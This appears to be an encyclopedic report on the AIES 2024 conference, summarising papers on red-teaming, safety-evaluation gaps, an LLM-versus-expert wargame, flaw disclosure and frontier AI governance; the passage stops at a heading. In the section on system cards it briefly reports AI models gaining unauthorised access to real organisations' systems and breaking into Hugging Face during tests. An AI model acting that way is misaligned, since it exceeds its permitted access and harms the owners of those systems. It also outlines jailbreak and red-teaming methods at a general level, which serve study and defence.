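# AIES 2024, the Seventh AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

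## How the conference was organised and what it covered

The AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting about the effects of AI on people and societies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose members are mostly AI researchers, runs it jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing as a whole. It first took place in 2018, and AAAI (2026) now counts it among its flagship conferences. The seventh edition took place in San Jose, California, on 21–23 October 2024. In *AIES-24 Preface*, its two co-chairs, Das and Green (2024), described the conference's mission as bringing scholars from many disciplines together to think about what AI systems do to human societies.

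Computing researchers publish at conferences more than researchers in most fields do. They submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the accepted papers go into a volume of proceedings that carries much the same weight as a journal. AIES follows this model, but it also wants to attract philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and many of their journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. In its call for papers, AIES (2024) therefore let researchers publish only a one-page abstract of an accepted paper, with a link to the full text. Papers went through the same review either way, and reviewers and authors did not see each other's names.

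The call also allowed authors to polish their own prose with large language models, which are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Authors could not submit text that a model had generated unless it was part of an experiment.

### Growth and selection

AIES began as a small gathering alongside the main AAAI conference and later became a separate event. In *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025), the AIES organisers listed the figures for every year so far, and the acceptance rates below are calculated from them.

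| Year | Papers submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Program committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

(The 2018 row conflicts slightly with the organisers' own prose. The program co-chairs of both 2024 and 2025 wrote that the first meeting had 57 papers, where the table has 61.)

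For 2024 and 2025, "submitted" means sent out for review. The chairs had already rejected a handful of papers without review, so the true acceptance rates are a little lower. In 2024, a program committee of 219 volunteers had 468 papers to review, and the conference accepted 150.

Submissions had stayed between 162 and 278 for six years, then almost doubled in 2024 and rose by another 60% in 2025. The acceptance rate hardly changed over those two years. The 2025 co-chairs called that year's selection the most competitive to date, although the acceptance rate was lower in 2023. They took the surge in submissions as a sign that the social implications of AI were no longer a niche subject. The timing fits that interpretation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and language models appear throughout the 2024 programme.

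The committee grew more slowly than the number of papers between 2023 and 2024, so papers per member rose from 1.7 to 2.1. The 2025 organisers then more than tripled the committee, which brought the figure down to 1.1.

AIES met in Madrid in 2025, its first time in continental Europe, and in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) listed four keynotes, six paper sessions and four discussion sessions for Malmö. AAAI (2026) published the main-track papers from that meeting in four volumes of proceedings, the last of which also contains student abstracts.

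### Organisers, sponsors and speakers

Sanmay Das of George Mason University and Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University chaired the 2024 conference. Kush Varshney of IBM Research, Marianna Ganapini of Union College, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, ran the selection of papers as program co-chairs. AIES draws its program co-chairs each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. Emanuelle Burton of the University of Illinois and Yi Fang of Santa Clara University chaired the student program, which helped students from around the world attend, paired them with senior scholars, and let them present their dissertation research.

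The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University hosted the conference, and the sessions took place at a convention centre a few miles away. AI Matters' *Conference Reports* (2025) lists the sponsors as Google DeepMind, Google, Salesforce (printed as "Google Salesforce", presumably a slip), Sony AI, IBM, eBay and JPMorgan Chase. The US National Science Foundation and ACM's special interest group on AI paid for the student program, with help from AAAI. Companies that build and use AI therefore covered part of the cost of a conference where researchers examine them, and one of these companies employed a program co-chair. Anonymous review limits what a sponsor could do with that position, but it doesn't affect which researchers can afford to do the work.

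The conference had one keynote a day, given by Diyi Yang (Stanford University) on Monday, David Danks (University of California San Diego) on Tuesday, and danah boyd (Microsoft Research and Georgetown University) on Wednesday. The schedule from AIES (2024) lists the speakers but not the titles of their talks.

Danks and boyd both gave other talks in 2024, which indicate their interests but not what they said in San Jose. Danks works across philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning, and sat on the US National AI Advisory Committee. In March he gave a keynote at his own university titled *The Ethical and Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (UC San Diego, 2024). The Information Law and Policy Centre in London published an abstract for a lecture in which boyd set out to criticise "solutionism" (ILPC, 2024). In boyd's view, technologists and policymakers both talk as though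 their own intervention will determine the future, and would do better to think of themselves as intervening in something they do not control. In November, less than four weeks after San Jose, boyd spoke in Edinburgh on the difficulties of pursuing responsible AI, as boyd and Doyuran (2025) recount in *A Sociology of Dragons*.

Tuesday opened with a roundtable on teaching. The panellists were Burton, Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, Amy J. Ko of the University of Washington, Amanda McCroskery of Google DeepMind and Marty J. Wolf of Bemidji State University (Smith, 2024, *#AIES2024 conference schedule*).

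### Talks and posters

Authors presented 40 of the 150 papers as talks and the other 110 as posters, printed summaries that they stood beside and discussed with attendees. The talks were split into ten one-hour sessions of four papers each. No two sessions overlapped, so one person could hear all 40 talks.

The program co-chairs wrote in the preface that talks and posters were equally prestigious. They had sorted papers between the two formats to make coherent sessions that fit within two and a half days. This matters to anyone judging a paper's quality by its format, because several of the papers on governing advanced AI were posters. However, all four prize-winning papers were given as talks. If the prizes had been assigned at random among the 150 papers, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 220, so the two decisions were probably connected.

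The session titles below are AIES's own, and each session is listed with two example papers. The term "foundation model", which recurs below, means a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses. Most large language models are foundation models, as are many systems that handle images.

| Session | Example papers |
|---|---|
| 1. Algorithmic Implications of Regulations | *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*; *You Still See Me* |
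| 2. Large Language Model Alignment | *Learning When Not to Measure*; *PoliTune* |
| 3. Excluded Knowledges and Openness | *What Makes An Expert?*; *Decolonial AI Alignment* |
| 4. Governance and Implications | *An FDA for AI?*; *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* |
| 5. Responsible AI Tools and Transparency | *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*; *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* |
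| 6. Biases in Foundation Models I | *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening*; *Automate or Assist?* |
| 7. Human-AI Relationships | *Beyond Interaction*; *Unsocial Intelligence* |
| 8. Algorithms | *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*; *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* |
| 9. Evaluating Risks and Harms | *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*; *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* |
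| 10. Biases in Foundation Models II | *LLM Voting*; *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* |

Bias and fairness were the most visible theme. Eight of the forty talk titles used one of the two words, and two sessions had "bias" in their names. European law was another theme, with talks on explaining automated decisions under it, on fairness under the EU's data protection rules and its AI Act, and on content moderation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

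The posters listed by AIES covered a wider range of topics, including speech recognition for children, caste stereotypes in image generators, the environmental impact of adapting models, language models in simulated wargames, and the uneven spread of computing power between countries.

Session 9 covered testing, including red-teaming and safety evaluations. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave badly in order to find its flaws. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause, or does cause, a given kind of harm. Two posters covered the role of outsiders. One was about whether public or private bodies should audit advanced AI. An audit is a check of a system or company against a stated standard by someone other than the team that built it. The other poster was about flaw disclosure, an agreed procedure for outsiders to report a system's faults and for its maker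 to respond.

The governance papers use some specialised terms. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. *An FDA for AI?* is about approval regulation, in which nobody may sell or use a product until a public agency has judged the evidence for it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* is about regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense.

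Session 2, which had "alignment" in its title, was mostly about whose values a model reflects, judging by the titles of its four talks. One talk theorised ethical alignment, and another studied cultural hegemony. *PoliTune* examined how the choice of data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) affects a model's economic and political slant. The last looked at how language models apply constitutional principles. Researchers who worry about advanced AI generally use "alignment" differently, to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. They fear a capable system that pursues something else.

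The word "alignment" appears in a similar sense elsewhere on the programme. Varshney's own talk, *Decolonial AI Alignment*, was in the session on excluded knowledges. A talk in session 8 covered the practical difficulty of aligning models to "situated human values" through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. William Rathje, who gave the first talk in session 2, also had a student poster on what alignment might gain from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. A year later in Madrid, one discussion session was titled "Alignment with Whom?". None of the forty talk titles in 2024 mentions deception by models or loss of human control.

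### The prizes

The conference awarded four prizes:

- Best paper went to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley H. Deng, Zachary C. Lipton and Hoda Heidari.
- The runner-up was *Beyond Interaction*, on relationships between people and AI assistants. Arianna Manzini wrote it with Geoff Keeling, Lize Alberts, Shannon Vallor, Meredith Ringel Morris and Iason Gabriel.
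- The student prize went to *Automate or Assist?*, on using computer models to find gendered language in the transcripts of US death-penalty trials. Andrea W. Wen-Yi wrote it with Kathryn Adamson, Nathalie Greenfield, Rachel Goldberg, Sandra Babcock, David Mimno and Allison Koenecke.
- The student runner-up was *You Still See Me*, on data protection and AI surveillance, by Rui-Jie Yew, Lucy Qin and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

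Feffer, Vallor and Koenecke are also on the program committee listed in the preface. Such overlap is normal in computing, where conference reviewers are mostly people who also submit papers.

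## Testing AI models for harm

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the best paper at AIES 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked what red-teaming consists of and how much assurance it can give. Companies and governments were both relying on the practice to make AI safer. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and directed federal agencies to draw up guidelines for it. The order's definition did not specify who should do the testing, which flaws they should look for, or what had to happen once they found some.

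Feffer and colleagues searched news stories and reports and found six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention. They also searched five online libraries for "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards), followed up references, and ended up with 104 research papers. Finally, they read the comments about red-teaming that companies, academics and civil society groups had sent to NIST, the US standards agency. Even companies that had already red-teamed their models wanted concrete guidance from NIST.

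### What red teams did

The six exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the model tested, who the testers were, and what the company did with the results. Some had a narrow target, such as risks to national security. More often the testers had a broad instruction to find "harmful" behaviour.

The choice of testers mattered a lot. Some companies picked experts in fields like law, medicine and national security and set few limits on their time. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and people at the live event could do only one. Some testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and may have left harder attacks untried. Language models can also generate the attacks, but the software that judges the answers is trained on existing collections of offensive text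 and recognises only the kinds of offence in them.

Companies published specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six cases, and in one of those the company released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Nobody published complete costs, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they could afford to do the same. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to hold back the model. This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search of public reports is unlikely to find a model that a company quietly shelved. It is more troubling that companies often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had worked.

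The research papers varied just as much. In 20, people wrote and checked the attacks by hand. Another 42 used AI to help, usually to generate test prompts. In 14, a program altered a prompt step by step until it caused a failure, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as a stage of training or a language that the safeguards covered poorly.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about whether the output is harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees, as with leaking private data. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks, 19 on consentive ones, 14 on both and 2 on neither, and concluded that researchers were putting undue effort into disputed harms.

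That conclusion is weaker than the rest of the paper. A standard test in this field is to ask a model for bomb-making instructions, which counts as dissentive because similar information is easy to find elsewhere. As the paper notes, researchers use this request because developers say their models should refuse it. If the model answers, the safeguard is brittle, even if the answer is useless. The method that got the answer may also work for requests that nobody would defend, so these papers can be relevant to consentive risks too.

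### Security theater, and the case for red-teaming

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase more narrowly than their title suggests. They accept that companies may red-team effectively in private. They object to treating red-teaming as the answer to every worry about a model, because each exercise covers only some of the possible flaws and there is no standard for what a company must report. A regulator therefore learns very little from a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model.

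The best argument for red-teaming is that in all six of these cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A fixed test can only measure what its designers thought of, while a person trying to break a system can follow up whatever looks promising. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, adds that red teams imitate real attacks on a complete product. Safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, mostly examine the model by itself. This matters when the product can read a user's email or run code, because the weakness may lie in how the model is connected to those tools.

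Both positions can be right. If a red team finds a serious flaw, the flaw exists whatever methods the team used, but finding nothing means little until one knows who looked, for how long and with what access.

Feffer and colleagues therefore end with a bank of questions. Before testing starts, a company should say which version of the model it is testing and with which safeguards, what harm it is looking for and why, how much risk is acceptable, and what would count as success. It should also say who is on the team, what expertise and incentives they have, and how many of them are outsiders. Other questions cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, methods and access to the model. Afterwards, the company should say who may read the findings, what the exercise cost, who is responsible for fixing the flaws, and how anyone will check the fixes. The researchers offer the bank as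 a starting point and leave testing it to later work.

### The questions applied to a 2026 system card

A system card describes a new AI model and how its developer tested it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It includes a summary by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR (2026) published the same text separately with a note on its terms. The table matches statements from these documents to the question bank. The matching is this report's own interpretation, which neither Anthropic nor Feffer's team has endorsed.

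| Question | Answer for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Which version, with which safeguards? | Anthropic tested the model as an agent (acting on a computer) without the extra safeguards that customers get. For covert influence campaigns it used a variant with reduced safety training. |
| What harm? | The listed risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and a sharp acceleration of AI research. |
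| How much risk is acceptable? | Anthropic sets thresholds for the gravest risks. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. |
| What time and access did testers have? | METR had access through the developer interface for 10 business days and used five tasks. |
| What incentives did testers have? | METR worked under an unpaid agreement. |
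| What did the tests find? | As an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity. |
| What did the company do about the risks? | Anthropic kept its expanded biological safeguards and temporarily set its defences against jailbreaks to block more. |
| Who controlled the report? | METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. |

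These answers are fairly specific, and some are unflattering to the company. The answers about harm and acceptable risk are much more precise than the open-ended "harmful behaviour" common in the 2024 sample. Independence is the weaker point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a second firm, Frontier Design, as outside evaluators, but METR looked only at AI research and did not try to check the model against Anthropic's thresholds or judge its alignment. Ten working days is also short compared with the six or seven months that some expert teams had in 2023. Much of this work measures what the model can do rather than attacking its safeguards, so the question bank fits some rows better than others.

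Testers now must also check whether the test is contained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests.

### What safety evaluations leave out

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed the full range of evaluation methods, including red-teaming, in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. The sixteen researchers, all at Google DeepMind, searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' own documents, and invited submissions through an online form. They included publications from between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content). They found more than 200 evaluations, which they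 sorted by method, type of output, six areas of risk, and how much of the surrounding context each one took into account.

The idea of context comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper on the same survey, which distinguishes three layers. Take the risk that a model gives out dangerous biological information:

- At the capability layer, testers examine the model alone and check whether it produces such information.
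- At the human interaction layer, they study people. They might measure how likely users are to follow dangerous instructions by accident, or how much difficulty someone with bad intentions has in putting the information to use.
- At the systemic impact layer, they estimate effects on society, for instance by modelling how a new biological hazard might spread.

A result at one layer isn't enough to establish what happens at the others. A model might produce alarming text that no user can act on, or harmless-looking advice that misleads thousands of people.

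Rauh and colleagues found that most evaluations were at the capability layer and few studied users or society. Evaluations of broader effects were more common for some risks, such as harm to jobs and the environment. Capability evaluations are more common overall partly because anyone with access to a model can run automated tests on it. Studies of people need participants and time, and outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data or filters.

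The other two gaps concern the types of output tested and the risks covered. Most evaluations dealt only with text. Four covered audio output and none covered video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. Toxic output or the misrepresentation of social groups was the subject of 95 evaluations, and even these were narrow. Of the 95, 21 measured whether a system associated jobs with men or women, and six of those measured nothing else. Evaluations were scarcest for malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and social and environmental damage. These counts reflect the tools researchers had and don't measure how dangerous each risk was. The survey covered only publications in English, and the team did not grade the evaluations for quality.

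Adapting old tests to fill the gaps creates problems. Two well-known sets of test sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, were meant to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers made them the standard tests of social bias, a much broader problem, and then copied the approach for images. Speech can be cheaply turned into text so that text-based tests will work, but the transcript loses sarcasm and can't show that a system has imitated a real person's voice.

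Later work also describes this shortage. *The Evals Gap* (2024), published by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research three weeks after the conference, warns that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good evaluations exist and underestimate how long they take to develop. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), which cites Rauh's survey, calls for measures that apply to real-world performance and for institutions to maintain them.

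Companies now study people as well as models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves what people can do, alongside automated tests and expert red-teaming. Anthropic may skip these trials for models that are no more capable than its existing ones, because it considers the trials unlikely to change the verdict. This is sensible for any single model, but it means that evidence about people is among the first to be dropped.

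### A wargame with human experts for comparison

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provided a human baseline for military decisions. They grouped 214 national security experts into 48 teams and compared their choices with those of teams simulated by language models.

The scenario was a fictional crisis in 2026 between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Players advised the US president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused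 Chinese casualties, and China either sought to escalate or tried to keep the status quo. Across both moves, players could choose from 21 actions.

The researchers ran the same game with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulating 80 games for each set-up. A single model played a whole team, writing out a discussion among six advisers before choosing.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A "match" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action. With 48 human teams, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the counts probably overstate the agreement. The counts also give every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

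All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets, and after the accident all three models favoured a surge in defence production. Experts who had de-escalated in the first move took an aggressive action in the second 65% of the time. The figure was 73% for GPT-4 (a difference within the margin of error), 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

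The simulated discussions were poor because advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions, but longer discussions made the choices more aggressive. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a stand-in for people that a detail of the set-up affected the outcome when the players' characters did not.

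All three models are now several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers expected better models to produce better discussions, but doubted that further training would make strategic preferences predictable. Using simulated people in tests is still a problem. In 2026 Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, and a variant without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

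### Reporting flaws after release

No test before release will find everything, so outsiders need a way to report what they discover later. Software security has had one for decades: the finder tells the maker in private, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why this doesn't transfer directly. Everyone expects an AI model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may prove nothing. Social bias also falls outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. They propose to call something a flaw if it is unexpected and conflicts with the purpose and limits that the maker has set for the system. Their procedure works as follows:

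1. The company publishes a document that states what the system is for, what its limits are, and which known faults it does not plan to fix.
2. A user who finds a problem submits the inputs and the unwanted outputs, and explains how they contradict the document.
3. The company checks that the examples show what the user says they show.
4. It then decides whether the problem is within the stated limits and breaks a stated aim. It may ask for more data, or reject the report because the examples are unrepresentative.
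5. After a rejection, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine the company's confidential data and recognise the flaw against the company's wishes.
6. Once a report succeeds, the examples stay on file for automatic retesting, since a later version of the model may bring the flaw back.

One objection is that the company writes the standard by which others judge it, so it will have few flaws if it promises little. Cattell and colleagues answer with a "common use" clause, which brings a use of a general-purpose model within the procedure when enough people use it that way, even if the company never mentioned that use. They don't specify how many people are enough. They planned to try the scheme at DEF CON in 2024, with real companies responding to reports and independent experts settling disputes.

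The scheme also assumes that companies will want to take part, since early warning is in their interest. In the best paper, Feffer and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They found that developers' public responses to jailbreak research were muted and most of the flaws persisted. In one exception, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. OpenAI made changes only after publication, which suggests that publicity was more effective than the private warning.

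People who report flaws may also be taking a risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that companies' terms of service make some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, and proposes that developers commit to protecting testers who act in good faith. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also calls for protection, along with standard report forms and coordination centres. A centre would send each report to everyone subscribed to a relevant tag, so Meta, for example, could receive all reports about a version of its Llama model.

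Developers have most visibly adopted the bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report faults. Google and Microsoft already had bounties for AI when Cattell's team was writing, and Anthropic listed one in July 2026 among its protections against its models helping with biological weapons. The company offering a bounty usually decides which faults qualify. Microsoft's programme, for instance, excluded attacks that hide instructions in a model's input unless they exposed other users' private information.

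A bounty at one company also poorly suits a flaw that several companies' models share. If one company fixes its model and publishes the details first, attackers may learn how to exploit the others. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a newer reporting system and builds on Cattell's work, identifies coordination among companies in such cases as especially difficult.

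## Proposals for governing frontier AI developers

Flaw disclosure relies on outsiders noticing that something is wrong. They often can't with a frontier model, because only the developer knows how it trained the model, what internal tests found, and which accidents nearly happened. Papers at AIES 2024 considered confidential reporting, official approval before release, and inspection by public bodies as ways for governments to close this gap.

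### Confidential reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that all developers of frontier models regularly share safety information with governments, each other and independent experts. Existing public databases of AI harms mostly cover past harm. The proposed reporting would also cover near misses and dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused.

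| Developers would report | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Design, data and computing power for current and upcoming training runs; what people use the model for | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; signs that a model can deceive people or help with cyberattacks or weapons | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
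| Protective measures | Safeguards against misuse; security standards; screening of staff and customers; cases where these failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

In the biology example, only governments would see which biological data went into training. Governments, other developers and the experts would all learn whether the model could help someone make a controlled pathogen. The categories are hard to separate because a new alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues do not specify how to separate them or when developers should report.

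The main protection for trade secrets is to give each recipient only the information it needs. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design and training methods. Rivals and outside experts could receive the report without the company's name, although they might guess the name from the details. Governments would see the name, but a company could send its most dangerous findings to only some agencies. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own.

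In the voluntary version, companies would commit jointly in advance so that none takes the risk of openness alone. They might also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. In the legally required version, the state could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and use approved auditors to detect it. The state would also protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part, and fund the agencies that read the reports.

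Without that protection, a company that must hand over every test result could be sued over what it reports, so its safest course would be to test less. But a broad protection could also shield a company from responsibility for the fault it reports, and the paper doesn't settle how far the protection should extend. Two of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind and Kolt did the research there, which may help explain why the paper gives so much weight to companies' concerns.

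*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers regularly and publicly release reports based on those that social media companies issue about government requests and removed posts. Each developer would answer the same 100 questions about the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. A developer that declined to answer a question would say so and ideally explain why.

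Bommasani and colleagues compared their list of 100 items with six government policies. The EU's AI Act covered 30 of the items and President Biden's executive order covered five, while 57 appeared in none of the policies. The order was the only one of the six that sent information solely to the government. Publication lets customers, journalists and researchers compare companies, but it is a poor way to share details that would help an attacker. It also doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate. Social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check their reports, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

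Companies' openness has gone up and down since then. In 2023, an index based on the same approach gave ten developers an average score of 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, so its average is not strictly comparable with the 2024 one.

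### Approval before release

Reporting informs a government but doesn't stop a release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, a power it gained after a company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 that it had checked only for flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required evidence that drugs were safe before they were sold. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

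*Certified Safe* (2024), a separate proposal for regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs, describes the current drug approval process. A company first studies a drug's dose and toxicity, then tests it on patients in several phases of trials, which can involve thousands of people. It submits all the results to the FDA, whose reviewers have six to ten months to decide and can investigate the evidence themselves. Monitoring continues after approval.

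In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether this could work for frontier models. Carpenter had earlier written *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA. They conclude that a simple copy of the system would fit badly, for four reasons:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed substance, given at a known dose for a named illness. A developer can update a model, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed the tests.
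- **Nobody knows the odds of some harms.** Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A drug trial counts outcomes that doctors can recognise, but it is unclear what to count when testing for a harm that has never occurred.
- **Harm may spread.** A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient. A model can harm people who have never used it.
- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build the product, so a licence for the first company doesn't control what the others do.

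Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for approval regulation. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator would have few to examine. Development also passes through recognisable stages at which an agency could step in. Developers know far more about their models than the public does, and requiring approval gives them a reason to collect evidence that they might otherwise not.

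The number of models that need approval may not stay small. A regulator could select them by the computing power used to train them, but developers keep getting better performance from less computing power. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Mistral-7B, a language model from late 2023 that outperformed Gopher, the best of 2021, at one-fortieth of the size.

Approval before release may also come too late. An untested drug in a laboratory poses little danger to the public, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer could use it internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring companies to get permission before training as well as before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The incident supports this concern, because approval that applied only to sales would not have covered the test.

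Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and think better tests could remove some of the obstacles. Gaps in safety evaluation are therefore a central problem for their proposal, because an agency needs tests that can justify its decision to grant or refuse approval.

### Who should do the testing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, ask who should carry out such tests. They studied nine existing inspection systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU for large online platforms. To estimate how many people a government would need for AI, they scaled the staffing of the US public bodies to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year.

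| What inspectors check | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Safety of aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Companies' annual accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |
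| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | No estimate | No estimate |
| Large online platforms (EU) | No estimate | No estimate |

Public bodies do much of the work themselves in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms do most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there is a great deal to check and mistakes are less dangerous. Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step method:

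1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to check, or the evidence is sensitive.
2. Find out who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose an auditor to match. Critical audits call for a public body or specialists whom it appoints. A company may choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

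A red-teaming exercise can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a weapon could kill many people outside the company, and nobody knows exactly how large the risk is. The test takes specialists a lot of manual work, may require access to the model's inner workings, and produces results that could help an attacker. These are all reasons to use an independent auditor. Because few companies make such models, a public body could manage the number of tests if it had the expertise. Government specialists would run the exercise and judge the results, with help from the company's engineers. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors.

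A standard set of multiple-choice questions is cheap to run and reveals little sensitive information, so Stein and colleagues would leave most tests of this kind to private firms under public supervision. They would do the same with audits of companies' management and most audits of their security.

They conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditors, paid for by a mix of taxes and industry fees. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The three fields where public bodies are most involved give figures from 100 to 2,000 people, and the top figure comes from multiplying a staff of 40. The case studies also describe who inspects each industry but don't measure whether the inspections work. Even so, the EU is far below the range, with 36 people in its evaluation unit just before its enforcement powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with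 a 36-person team*).

### Industry influence

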